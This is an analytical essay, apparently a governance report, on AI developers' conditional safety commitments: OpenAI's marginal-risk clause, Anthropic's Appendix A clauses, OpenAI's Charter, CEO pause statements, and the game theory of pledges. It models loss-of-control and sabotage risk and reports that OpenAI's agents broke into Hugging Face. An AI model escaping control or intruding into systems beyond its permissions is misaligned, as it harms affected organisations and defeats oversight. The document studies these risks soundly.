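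The success rates are out of date. In 2024 they generally rose as either model in the pair improved, and today's open-weight models are far more capable than Llama 2. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from 2025. Better reasoning makes misuse more feasible if users can still get around a model's safeguards, and further training can weaken those safeguards. More capable open-weight models could either raise or lower the risk from combining models. An attacker who can now do everything with one downloaded model no longer needs a second, but one whose downloaded model still can't do a crucial step can pair it with a model that can, and the downloaded model will do much better on the other steps than before. The same proposal says that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what is already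 available, so developers often lack the evidence to tell these cases apart.

### Accidents and loss of control

Many harms involve no attacker. A chatbot may give dangerous medical advice or deepen a user's delusions, and Williams and colleagues point out that such accidents increase with the number of people exposed. The people harmed are not looking for the least careful model, so it makes no difference to them that a rival offers one.

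Suppose a developer with safeguards has 500 million users and a rival without them has 50 million. Without safeguards, one user in a million comes to serious harm each year, and with safeguards one in ten million does. Each company's model then harms 50 people a year. If the developer drops its safeguards, its model will harm 500 people a year, and the total will rise from 100 to 550.

The developer might fairly reply that strict safeguards annoy users and drive them to the rival, where they are less safe. But in this example, losing users would not raise the total above what it would be if the developer dropped its safeguards for everyone. If 100 million users left, the total would be 190. If all 500 million left, it would be 550, the same as without the safeguards.

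This objection is weaker against OpenAI's clause than the brief suggests. OpenAI's framework covers only biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Bad health advice falls under other policies. But the risk of large accidents can also grow with use. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the danger came from the agents themselves. A company that runs more agents with weaker monitoring gives them more opportunities to do something similar.

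The argument is weakest for loss of control, because one model's risk of escaping human control does not make another model safer. If two companies' models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. With five such models, it is 4.9%. If the second company's safeguards keep its own model's risk at 0.1%, dropping them raises the total risk from about 1.1% to 1.99%, an increase of roughly 80%.

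The two risks may not be independent. If both models would escape only under the same circumstances, perhaps because both companies use the same flawed training method, the total risk could stay at 1%, and the second company would add little risk. But Williams and colleagues suggest that escaped models might amplify one another's harmful behavior or exchange code and strategies, which could make them harder to control than either would be alone.

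Choosing a baseline for the added risk is also difficult. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a way to measure added risk by first estimating how likely each step of a scenario would be without language models, using historical rates, case studies and expert judgment. This works for cyberattacks, since people carried them out long before language models existed. Loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline, because they cannot happen without an AI system.

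OpenAI's clause makes no exception for these cases. It covers AI self-improvement, which OpenAI tracks partly because very fast progress could threaten human control of the system.

### When a small increase is still too much

Even if lowering safeguards would add little to the total risk, it doesn't follow that the developer should do so to save money. The developer should weigh its saving against the added harm, which would fall on other people, and that harm can be large even when it is small relative to the existing risk. Suppose careless rivals have created a 10% yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people, and one more developer raises it to 10.1%. The total risk grows by only a hundredth, but that means ten more expected deaths a year.

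*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point with the analogy of a virus laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The laboratory then learns of another careless laboratory. Over a year, one such laboratory has an 11.4% chance of starting at least one pandemic, and two have a 21.4% chance. It would be odd for the first laboratory to treat the second as a reason to relax.

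Commenters on the post argued about how small one developer's share of the risk could be. One reasoned that with three to ten leading developers, the added risk from each should be only three to ten times lower than the total. That is about right when the risks are low. If three developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the third adds 0.98 points to a total of 2.97%. But if each had an 80% chance, the third would add only 3.2 points, raising the total from 96% to 99.2%. Developers can therefore use the argument to excuse the most when the situation is already the most dangerous.

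A commenter also objected that people who build advanced AI rarely justify it by saying that they add little risk, and instead believe that their involvement improves the odds of a good outcome. This argument is different and in some ways better, because a careful company might accept a weaker filter now to stay in business and influence what comes later. But it requires evidence that the company's presence makes things safer, and a rival's poor safeguards don't provide it.

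Lowering safeguards to match a weaker rival can also hurt the company itself. Williams and colleagues mention that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and that a company that lowers its safeguards may lose public trust and face legal liability.

### Choosing a baseline

Developers have a good reason to measure a model's marginal risk. Its total risk is very hard to estimate because catastrophes are rare and there is little data on them. It is easier to test whether people do better at a dangerous task with the model than without it, though the result depends on what the people without it can use instead.

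| Baseline | What the comparison measures | What moves the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Everything the model adds to search engines, textbooks and other tools | Developments outside AI |
| A fixed past date | What the model adds to the tools of that date | Nothing |
| The developer's own last model | One step in the developer's own progress | Each of its own releases |
| A rival's current model | What the model adds to the best tool on the market | Any rival's release, however careless |

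*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, by Alaga and Chen, sorts baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers' safety policies do not consistently specify which type they use. Without that information, "no significant uplift" could mean either that a model is nearly harmless or that it is about as dangerous as the most dangerous one already available.

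The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) presents the industry's case for a moving baseline. Threats change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI, and a standard fixed in 2023 does not account for these changes. A careful company may also be unable to sustain a fixed standard if no industry-wide or international rules bind its competitors. But the Forum also warns of "risk creep" and says an irresponsible company can shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model.

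A company that wants to know what will change if it releases a model tomorrow should compare the model with what people can already get today. That comparison is almost useless to a government that wants to know how dangerous AI has become. Difficulties start when a company finds that its release would add little risk and treats this as proof that the overall danger is low.

Anthropic and OpenAI each used a fixed baseline to decide whether a model needs biological safeguards, but let rivals' conduct affect how strong those safeguards must be. A fixed threshold therefore guarantees that the company will consider the danger, but not how much protection the public gets.

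Other industries also measure added risk, but they seldom set the standard by the worst performer. Under a European transport principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. That baseline also changes, but an operator cannot justify building a dangerous railway by pointing to one elsewhere. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures by arguing that a competitor had caused more deaths.

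They find a closer parallel in biosecurity, where people sometimes reason that one more laboratory adds little risk if several already work with the same virus. But those laboratories operate under strict outside supervision. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) similarly contrasts most mature safety-critical industries, which estimate risk before and after safeguards and judge it against a stable baseline, with AI companies, which increasingly measure the difference from baselines they choose themselves.

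### How small increases accumulate

A moving baseline can let the total risk grow without anyone deciding that it should, even if every company follows its rule. Suppose companies accept any new model that adds no more than 5% to the existing risk, and each new model then becomes part of the baseline for the next. If each model adds the full 5%, the risk grows by about 63% after ten models (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63) and more than doubles after 15.

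With a fixed baseline and a 20% limit on the total increase, the companies would have had to stop at the fourth model, when the increase reached 21.6%. The moving rule has no such stopping point. Risk also grows faster under it when there are more companies, since each can use the others' releases as its new baseline. If six developers each released three models a year, and each model raised the risk by 5%, the risk would be 2.4 times as high after a year.

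These figures assume that every model adds the full 5%, but some releases add no danger, and better defenses can lower the total. Still, a rule that checks only the latest step cannot detect how much risk has accumulated. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparisons with other language models can be useful but warns against relying on them alone, because that could lead to exponential growth in overall risk. It also rejects judging an open-weight release against the developer's previous one, calling this "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

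A rule can become looser over time even if it doesn't specify an acceptable increase in risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the heaviest checks for open models that exceed the best closed ones and only light measures, including self-governance, for those well below them. This makes sense as a way to direct scarce attention to new dangers. But if the best closed models moved well ahead during the year, an open model that needed a third-party audit in January might need only a simplified evaluation in December, even though it would be just as useful to a terrorist.

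Alaga and Chen recommend that developers specify which type of baseline they use, be more open about the factors that contribute to risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The last recommendation is the most demanding because someone has to track the total risk and decide what level is unacceptable, and no single developer has the information or authority to do that for the whole industry.

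This kind of drift is slow, but Williams and colleagues also describe a sudden version, in which one careless company leads many others to lower their safeguards at once. One company's policy can affect another's safeguards. For models below its critical threshold, Meta weighs benefits against risks, so it may release a model with fewer safeguards than a company that considers risk alone. Other companies that compare themselves with Meta could then cite that release as a reason to lower their own safeguards.

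Each company that lowers its safeguards to match a rival strengthens the argument for the next company to do the same. In the earlier table, weakening the filters did the most damage when few refused attackers could find help elsewhere. As more companies lower their safeguards, attackers have more places to go, so the remaining companies' filters prevent less harm. The last company with strong filters could accurately say that they made almost no difference, even though the companies together had caused a large increase in risk.

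### Staying more protective than the rival

OpenAI anticipated the danger of a race to the bottom, so it promises to stay more protective than the rival. Fortune reported that the clause still drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

OpenAI's promise does prevent one kind of race. If safeguards could be scored on a single scale and companies were free to undercut each other, a rival at 40 might lead another company to drop to 39, then a third to drop to 38, and so on. A company that keeps the promise can never score below the weakest company, so it cannot extend the decline.

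But the promise allows nearly everyone to fall almost to the level of whoever is already worst. If OpenAI's safeguards score 100 and the rival's score 40, OpenAI can drop to 41 and still keep the promise. Suppose five developers score 100, 90, 80, 70 and 40, and the first four adopt OpenAI's clause and lower their safeguards as far as this term permits. Those four end up at 41, and the average across all five falls from 76 to just under 41. If a newcomer then appears at 20, those four can drop to 21.

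OpenAI's promise is harder to interpret because safeguards can't all be measured on one scale. A company might have better filters than its rival but weaker monitoring, or give fewer people access to a less protected model. OpenAI does not explain how it would decide which combination was more protective.

Protection therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's other condition, that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Read strictly, this condition would usually rule out a drop from 100 to 41, because some attackers would not have switched to the rival. If OpenAI reads it loosely, the promise to stay ahead of the rival adds very little protection. The framework does not define "meaningfully". It also does not require OpenAI to count earlier adjustments, its own or others', so each of a series of small reductions could pass.

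A limit tied to OpenAI's own safeguards would be firmer. For example, the company could promise never to fall below 90% of the protection it had before the rival's release, or to restore the original level once the rival improved. A company would presumably hesitate to make such a promise because it would save less money and might lose more business to a careless competitor.

The Frontier Model Forum has suggested another approach, in which developers commit to standards "as stringent as the current ecosystem baseline" and share enough information about their safeguards for others to do the same. This leaves open which company sets the baseline. Among the five developers in the example, the strictest scores 100, the average is 76 and the weakest scores 40. Using the strictest as the baseline would require every other developer to strengthen its safeguards, while using the weakest would let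 developers lower theirs even further than OpenAI's clause would allow.

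## Clauses that promise restraint if rivals are behind or equally careful

A competitor condition can also add to a developer's duties. Under a lead clause, a developer promises to delay while it is clearly ahead of its rivals and has time to spare. Under a matching clause, it promises safeguards at least as good as theirs. Anthropic adopted both kinds of clause in February 2026, when it dropped its earlier promise to pause even if its rivals did not. The clauses are in Appendix A of its policy, now in version 3.4.

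### What Anthropic plans to do alone

The appendix builds on a table near the start of the policy. For each of four capability thresholds, Anthropic lists the safeguards it expects to put in place whatever other companies do, and then what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations guide its planning and its policy advocacy, but it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In shortened form, the table looks like this:

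| What the model can do | Anthropic's plan for itself | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as its present ones, including filters, access controls and security | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
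| Stand in for the rare experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons | Extend protections of the same strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting the worst threats | Make the same argument for well-funded teams, probably with much stronger security |
| Commit sabotage from a trusted position, for example inside an AI company | Report on its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that AI systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
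| Automate AI research or speed it up dramatically | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test its models' behavior and publish externally reviewed reports | Make a strong argument that neither users, thieves and insiders nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet its own recommendation for known weapons and for sabotage. It states no such expectation for novel weapons or automated research. The plan and the recommendation differ most in the last row, where Anthropic lists activities it plans to carry out but recommends achieving a result. A company could log every experiment it ran and still be unable to argue that its models were safe. Much of that plan also comes from Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals that the company describes as "not hard commitments".

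Appendix A is supposed to narrow the gap when Anthropic has a clear lead or can be confident that its rivals are being careful. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a blog post from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the old default. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals had weaker ones. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them only if others do the same or if it is well ahead.

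The two policies could lead to much the same result if Anthropic knew everything about its rivals. They differ when its knowledge is incomplete, because the old policy kept the strong safeguards in force unless Anthropic had a reason to lower them, while the new one leaves them optional unless Anthropic has evidence that requires them.

### Which models count as highly capable

The two clauses that can require a delay apply only to "highly capable" models. Section 3.6 of the policy defines these as models that cross the threshold for automated AI research, the last row of the table. Anthropic will consider the threshold crossed in either of two cases:

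- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.
- AI progress has accelerated dramatically. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

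Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, one year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Anthropic has changed this definition twice. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) defined a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic introduced the two-part test in April and made the acceleration part stricter in July. Suppose progress would have slowed from a ninefold gain a year to a threefold one, but help from AI keeps it at ninefold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would otherwise have been, because two years of threefold gains make a ninefold gain, but it is no faster than before. Anthropic decided not to count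 this case because it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.

The definition leaves out models that are dangerous in other ways. The appendix would not require Anthropic to delay a model that could help design a novel pathogen but did little for AI research, or one whose main danger is hacking, like OpenAI's Astra. The duty to delay therefore depends on a finding about Anthropic's own model as well as on its rivals. Whether that finding applies became a pressing question in the autumn of 2026.

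### The three scenarios

Appendix A has three scenarios, each with its own commitment.

| Anthropic's name for the scenario | Condition | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has developed a highly capable model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | Require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, in line with its industry recommendations. Delay development and deployment as needed, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead |
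| Competitors have strong safety measures | Anthropic has strong evidence about every competitor that has a highly capable model or soon will: each can make strong arguments that it has contained catastrophic risk | Meet or exceed these competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as Anthropic can judge it, for its own highly capable models. Delay development and deployment as needed until it can |
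| General upleveling | Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard is a significant improvement on its own, and could adopt it for similar or lower effort or cost | Make a significant effort to meet or exceed that standard, but not necessarily delay |

The lead clause sets the most demanding standard, because Anthropic must be able to argue that it has contained the risk, however careful anyone else is. But the size of the lead limits how long Anthropic has to wait. Anthropic gives no figure for a significant lead, so suppose the minimum is *m* months, the nearest rival is *L* months behind, and the missing safeguards will take *T* months. If the rival keeps up its pace, Anthropic must delay for *T* months or *L* − *m* months, whichever is shorter. With a six-month lead and a two-month minimum, it would have to finish safeguards that took three months. If they took nine, it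 could resume after four months, with less than half the work done.

The duty is also easier to end than to start. The lead clause takes effect only when Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival is close, but it ends once the company no longer believes it has that lead. A credible rumor about a rival's training run might be enough to end it.

When Anthropic no longer has a lead, the matching clause may apply. Anthropic then measures itself against its rivals only if they can argue that they have contained the risk, so matching them should bring it close to the same standard. A careless company far behind the frontier does not affect this clause, which is an improvement on Google DeepMind's early 2025 condition about protocols "across the field". But one careless company at the frontier is enough to stop the clause from applying. If Anthropic had four close rivals, each with an independent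 80% chance of being careful, the chance that all four were careful would be only about 41% (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

"General upleveling" is a weaker matching clause with a wider scope. It applies whether or not anyone has a highly capable model, so it could affect Anthropic's everyday safeguards. Williams and Freund welcome it as support for a "race to the top" and encourage other companies to copy it. Under this clause a careful rival can raise Anthropic's standard, whereas under OpenAI's marginal risk section a careless rival can lower OpenAI's. But Anthropic promises only to try, and the cost condition could excuse it from matching many safeguards. For example, Anthropic might reasonably decline to match an expensive monitoring system that Google could run cheaply on its own chips.

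### Where the duty to delay applies

The grid below applies when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and its safeguards fall short. A rival is "careful" if it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.

| | The nearest rivals are all careful | At least one of the nearest rivals is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic is clearly ahead** | Delay until it can argue that it has contained the risk, or until the lead is gone | Delay until it can argue that it has contained the risk, or until the lead is gone |
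| **Anthropic is level or behind** | Delay until its safeguards match its rivals' | No duty to delay |

Rivals' safeguards don't affect Anthropic's commitment to delay when it is clearly ahead, because no rival will soon have a comparable model. No clause in the appendix requires a delay if Anthropic is in a close race with a careless company. Anthropic argues that pausing in such a race would let the least careful developers set the pace. Critics can answer that the public most needs somebody to hold back in that situation.

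A company that knows little about its rivals will usually find that it has no duty to delay, just as it would if a rival were careless, because both clauses that require a delay depend on clear or strong evidence. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to determine which scenario applies and will have to use its judgment.

Even in a close race with a careless rival, Anthropic would have to keep its present protections against chemical and biological weapons. If it judged the industry-wide risk to be high, and justified going ahead partly because its own models added relatively little to it, it would also have to explain this in its next Risk Report, a public assessment it issues every three to six months. The report would have to compare its models and safeguards with competitors', describe the benefits of continuing, and list what Anthropic had done to encourage regulation.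 If this justification played a major role in the decision, the report would need approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which only gave advice under the 2024 footnote.

In the introduction to the appendix, Anthropic also writes that even in cases its clauses do not cover, it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. This sentence was not in Version 3.0, from 24 February, and first appeared in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April. Version 3.1 also added a statement that the commitments do not prevent other cautious steps, such as declining to train a model. Anthropic's change log describes that version's revisions as "mostly clarificatory".

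That description is fair, because the sentence creates no duty to pause. Anthropic would keep its word if it seriously considered a pause and decided against it. The sentence may still help employees who want to argue for a pause, because it shows that the policy doesn't limit pauses to the listed scenarios. Before Anthropic added the sentence, Williams and Freund found it unclear whether the company would pause even if it could not meet its unilateral commitments.

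### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI made an older and more drastic promise in its Charter, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) dates to April 2018. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, the company would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and it feared that the last stage of development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

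OpenAI's Charter applies when the company is behind a careful rival. Anthropic's matching clause would require a company in that position to match the rival's safeguards but let it keep racing, whereas the Charter requires it to leave the race, which gives the leader more time to be careful. This can work even if no other company has promised anything. If the leader is careless, though, OpenAI has promised nothing, and Anthropic's appendix has the same gap.

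OpenAI would also have to decide that a rival was close, shared its values and took enough care. At Davos in January 2026, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that AI better than humans at everything might be one to two years away, or a little longer. If that forecast applied to Anthropic's own models, it would come near the Charter's trigger. But OpenAI would have had to believe the forecast, regard Anthropic as careful and aligned with its values, and accept that Anthropic would get there first. It would not have had to step aside if it thought the two companies were level.

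The promise gained some official backing in 2025, when OpenAI restructured. The attorneys general of California and Delaware required the new for-profit company to adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. Not For Private Gain, a group that had criticized the original plan, welcomed this as an important concession in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). But the group noted that the promise would legally bind the company only if the certificate of incorporation included it, and the certificate did not.

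OpenAI published new principles in April 2026, and Euronews (2026) reported that they no longer included the promise to step aside. *Our principles* acknowledges that OpenAI's influence has grown considerably in recent years and promises that the company will be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, so it is unclear whether the company has withdrawn the promise or just stopped repeating it.

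### Chief executives who would slow down if others did

Some chief executives have made similar statements outside any policy. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate for a pause to let regulation and society catch up if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces his answer, which began "I think so". He added that he had always hoped the field would collaborate scientifically as AGI drew near.

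In the session with Amodei, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good but "would require some coordination". Amodei said he wished Hassabis's longer forecast of five to ten years were right. When the moderator suggested he could slow down, Amodei replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. If the United States stopped selling them chips, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out".

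Hassabis and Amodei had different conditions in mind. Hassabis was answering a question about a pause that every company joined. Amodei wanted Chinese developers to fall behind for lack of chips, after which the leading Western companies could reach an agreement. His idea resembles a lead clause for a group of companies, in which the group's lead over China would limit how long it could wait.

Neither statement was a commitment. Hassabis said he would probably advocate for a pause, which is different from saying Google would join one. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* described both men as wanting a slowdown that neither would begin alone.

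The protest campaign Stop The AI Race has tried to get firmer promises. In September 2025, it asked Hassabis to commit publicly to stopping if every other AI lab did, including those in the United States and China. It took his answer at Davos as a yes, then asked the same of Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk. The campaign's organizer, Michaël Trazzi, has stressed that what chief executives "expect" to do is not a commitment. PauseAI (2026), a separate group, helped bring more than 300 people to a protest in London in February to demand that chief executives publicly support a pause.

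The novelist Robin Sloan joined a Stop The AI Race march in San Francisco because the demand was clear and companies could conceivably meet it. The marchers wanted each chief executive to commit to pausing frontier model development if every other major lab "credibly does the same". An executive who expects some lab to refuse can make this promise without expecting to have to pause. SFist (2026), a local news site, observed that the condition would require agreement from all the Chinese companies. The promise would still be worth something if every lab made it, because none could then cite the others' unwillingness as a reason to continue.

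By the summer, companies and their employees were discussing what a joint slowdown would require. Philstar (2026) reported in June that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause. Several major companies in several countries, most notably the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time under rules everyone could verify. On 28 July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. According to Fortune (2026), the petition did not ask any company to slow down yet.

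Altman did not sign, but The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn* reports that he thought developers might need to slow down voluntarily. His company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which shook him. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him saying society might need time "to harden around some of these new capability levels".

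The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky's objection to the petition: "It is their company. They could just stop." The signatories can reply that a company that stops alone may only change which company leads. That explains why a chief executive might refuse to pause unilaterally, but not why he would refuse to publish a conditional pledge, which a company can do without Washington's help. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier labs to immediately establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026).

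Employees could also make conditional promises without waiting for their employers. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge to stop work on advancing AI models for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at every frontier lab sign it. Nobody would have to stop work alone, and because the signatures would be public, the condition would be much easier to check than a rival's safeguards. The proposal does not set either number and begins with a survey on whether employees would sign any version.

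## When conditional restraint can solve the collective action problem

Axios described the developers' predicament in July 2026 as a "classic prisoner's dilemma", because AI may be safer if everyone slows down but a company that slows alone risks defeat. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI progress. In economics, a game is a situation in which each party's result depends on what the others choose, and these descriptions fit two different games. In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer would race even if it knew its rival was holding back, so a conditional pledge fails unless something enforces it. In an assurance game, each developer would rather hold back if its rival did, and mainly worries about holding back alone.

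### A pledge that binds both developers

Suppose two developers each choose whether to race or show restraint, for example by keeping a costly safeguard or delaying a model. The table shows the scores for each outcome in a prisoner's dilemma, with the developer's own score first.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Developer races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

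A developer scores one point more by racing than by restraining, whatever its rival does (4 instead of 3 if the rival restrains, 1 instead of 0 if the rival races). Both developers therefore race and score 1, although each would have scored 3 if both had restrained.

Now suppose each developer can first sign a contract that a court will enforce. The contract requires a signer to restrain if the other developer has also signed, and otherwise leaves it free to race. If both sign, both restrain and score 3. If only one signs, the contract binds neither, so both race and score 1.

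| | Rival signs | Rival does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer signs** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Developer does not sign** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Signing is "weakly dominant", which means that it is never worse than refusing and sometimes better. A developer does not have to trust its rival to sign, because it loses nothing if it is the only one to do so. An unconditional promise to restrain could leave it with a score of 0.

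The contract must require both developers to exercise restraint once both have signed. If it required each to do so only after the other had started, both could keep racing while they waited, without breaching the contract.

Without the court, the contract fails. Once both developers have signed, they face the original choice again, and racing still pays 4 against 3.

Repeated interaction can sometimes keep developers to a pledge without a court to enforce it. Suppose the developers face the same choice every few months, and each restrains until the other breaks the pledge, then races forever. Economists call this strategy a grim trigger. If a developer values each round at a fraction *δ* of the round before, keeping the pledge is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), and breaking it is worth 4 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Keeping it is at least as good if *δ* is 1/3 or more.

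Slow detection makes restraint harder to sustain. If the rival needs *k* rounds to notice, the cheat scores 4 in each of them, and the condition becomes *δ*ᵏ ≥ 1/3. A patient developer with a *δ* of 0.9 would keep the pledge even if detection took ten rounds, but one with a *δ* of 0.7 would keep it only if detection took three or fewer. A developer that expects its next model to decide the whole race values later rounds little, so the threat of future racing would hardly affect it.

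### When a developer would rather restrain if its rival does

Changing the 4 to a 2 turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Developer races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A developer now does worse by racing past a careful rival than by restraining alongside it. This could happen if customers reward safety, or if a developer thinks its own racing might cause a disaster that ruins both companies. Restraint by both is then stable without a court to enforce it, because neither developer gains by switching to racing. But racing by both is also stable, because a developer that restrains alone sees its payoff fall from 1 to 0.

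The outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. If the rival restrains with probability *p*, restraint has an average payoff of 3*p* and racing has an average payoff of 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint therefore has the higher average payoff only if *p* is above 1/2.

A lowering clause can reduce how confident a developer needs to be in its rival's restraint. Suppose the developer can drop its safeguards soon after it finds that its rival is racing, and so ends up with 0.8 instead of 0. Restraint is then worth 3*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*), which exceeds 1 + *p* whenever *p* is above 1/6.

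| Score of a developer whose rival turns out to be racing | Probability of the rival's restraint needed |
|---|---|
| 0 (no exit) | 50% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 9% |

The strongest argument for lowering clauses is that they can lead a developer to start with restraint when it would otherwise race. If a developer sees a 30% chance that its rival will show restraint and has no exit, restraint is worth 0.9 and racing 1.3, so it races. With an exit, restraint is worth 1.46, so the developer at least begins with restraint. If both developers have such a clause and know it, each also has more reason to expect the other to begin with restraint.

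The clause produces extra restraint only from a developer whose confidence lies between 1/6 and 1/2. A more confident developer would have held back without it, and a less confident one would race even with it. A company that would have kept an unconditional promise on principle may hold back less if the promise includes the clause.

The score of 0.8 also depends on the assumption that a company can end its restraint with little lasting loss. A company can quickly relax a filter and win back some of the customers it annoyed, but if it has held back a training run for six months, it can't recover that time. The argument is therefore stronger for filters and monitoring than for pauses.

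In a prisoner's dilemma, the same clause doesn't help. A developer that restrains while its rival races still scores less than it would by racing (0.8 against 1), and one whose rival restrains still gains by racing (4 against 3). The clause protects a developer from being left behind but doesn't remove its incentive to get ahead. To remove that incentive, the developer's exit must also hurt the rival, so that racing past a restrained developer no longer scores 4. Pauses do this better than safeguards such as biology filters. A careless company would lose little if OpenAI weakened its filters, but it might lose its lead if OpenAI resumed a large training run.

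### "I will if you will" and "I will not if you do not"

A developer can make its restraint depend on a rival's in two ways. Under "I will if you will", it races until it has evidence that the rival is restrained. Under "I will not if you do not", it is restrained until it has evidence that the rival is racing.

As with Anthropic's old and new policies, the two forms differ when evidence about rivals is missing. In an assurance game, this difference can decide the outcome, because both restraint and racing sustain themselves once they begin. If two developers each wait to see restraint from the other, both will race, but if each holds back until it sees the other race, both will restrain themselves and neither will find a reason to stop. The second form is more vulnerable to false alarms, however, because a mistaken report that a rival is racing can end restraint that was working.

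Matching clauses have the first form and lowering clauses have the second, so Anthropic changed its default when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while careless rivals continue, "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. In terms of the assurance game, the company had become less confident that its rivals would show restraint and wanted a promise it could keep even if they raced.

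If other companies copy the new default, developers could want to hold back, comply fully with their policies and still race. Suppose two leading developers both adopt Anthropic's matching clause, and neither can yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The clause would not require either to delay, because neither would have a rival that meets the condition.

### Testing the clauses

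The enforceable contract worked because each developer's commitment took effect only when the other signed. Under a clause that depends only on a rival's safeguards, a developer can reward the rival for having already restrained itself, but not for agreeing to do so. The contract also needs a definite trigger, or each developer can decide for itself whether the other has complied. The relevant conduct must be observable, since a developer cannot respond to a breach it doesn't know about.

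Developers need a way to return to restraint because even careful companies sometimes fail. Under a grim trigger, one lapse or misunderstanding ends restraint for good. A clause that required both developers to restore their safeguards once the problem was fixed would keep some of the deterrent without making the effects of every mistake permanent.

Finally, the device has to include every developer whose racing could spoil the others' restraint. In the earlier example of four rivals, each 80% likely to be careful, the chance that all four were careful was 41%. That is too low to justify restraint for a developer without an exit, but more than enough for one with an exit worth 0.8. Each rival would need to be about 84% likely to be careful without the exit, but only about 64% likely with it.

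No published clause has all of these features.

| Clause | Does it connect with rivals' promises? | Definite trigger | Observable conduct | Way back to restraint | All relevant developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
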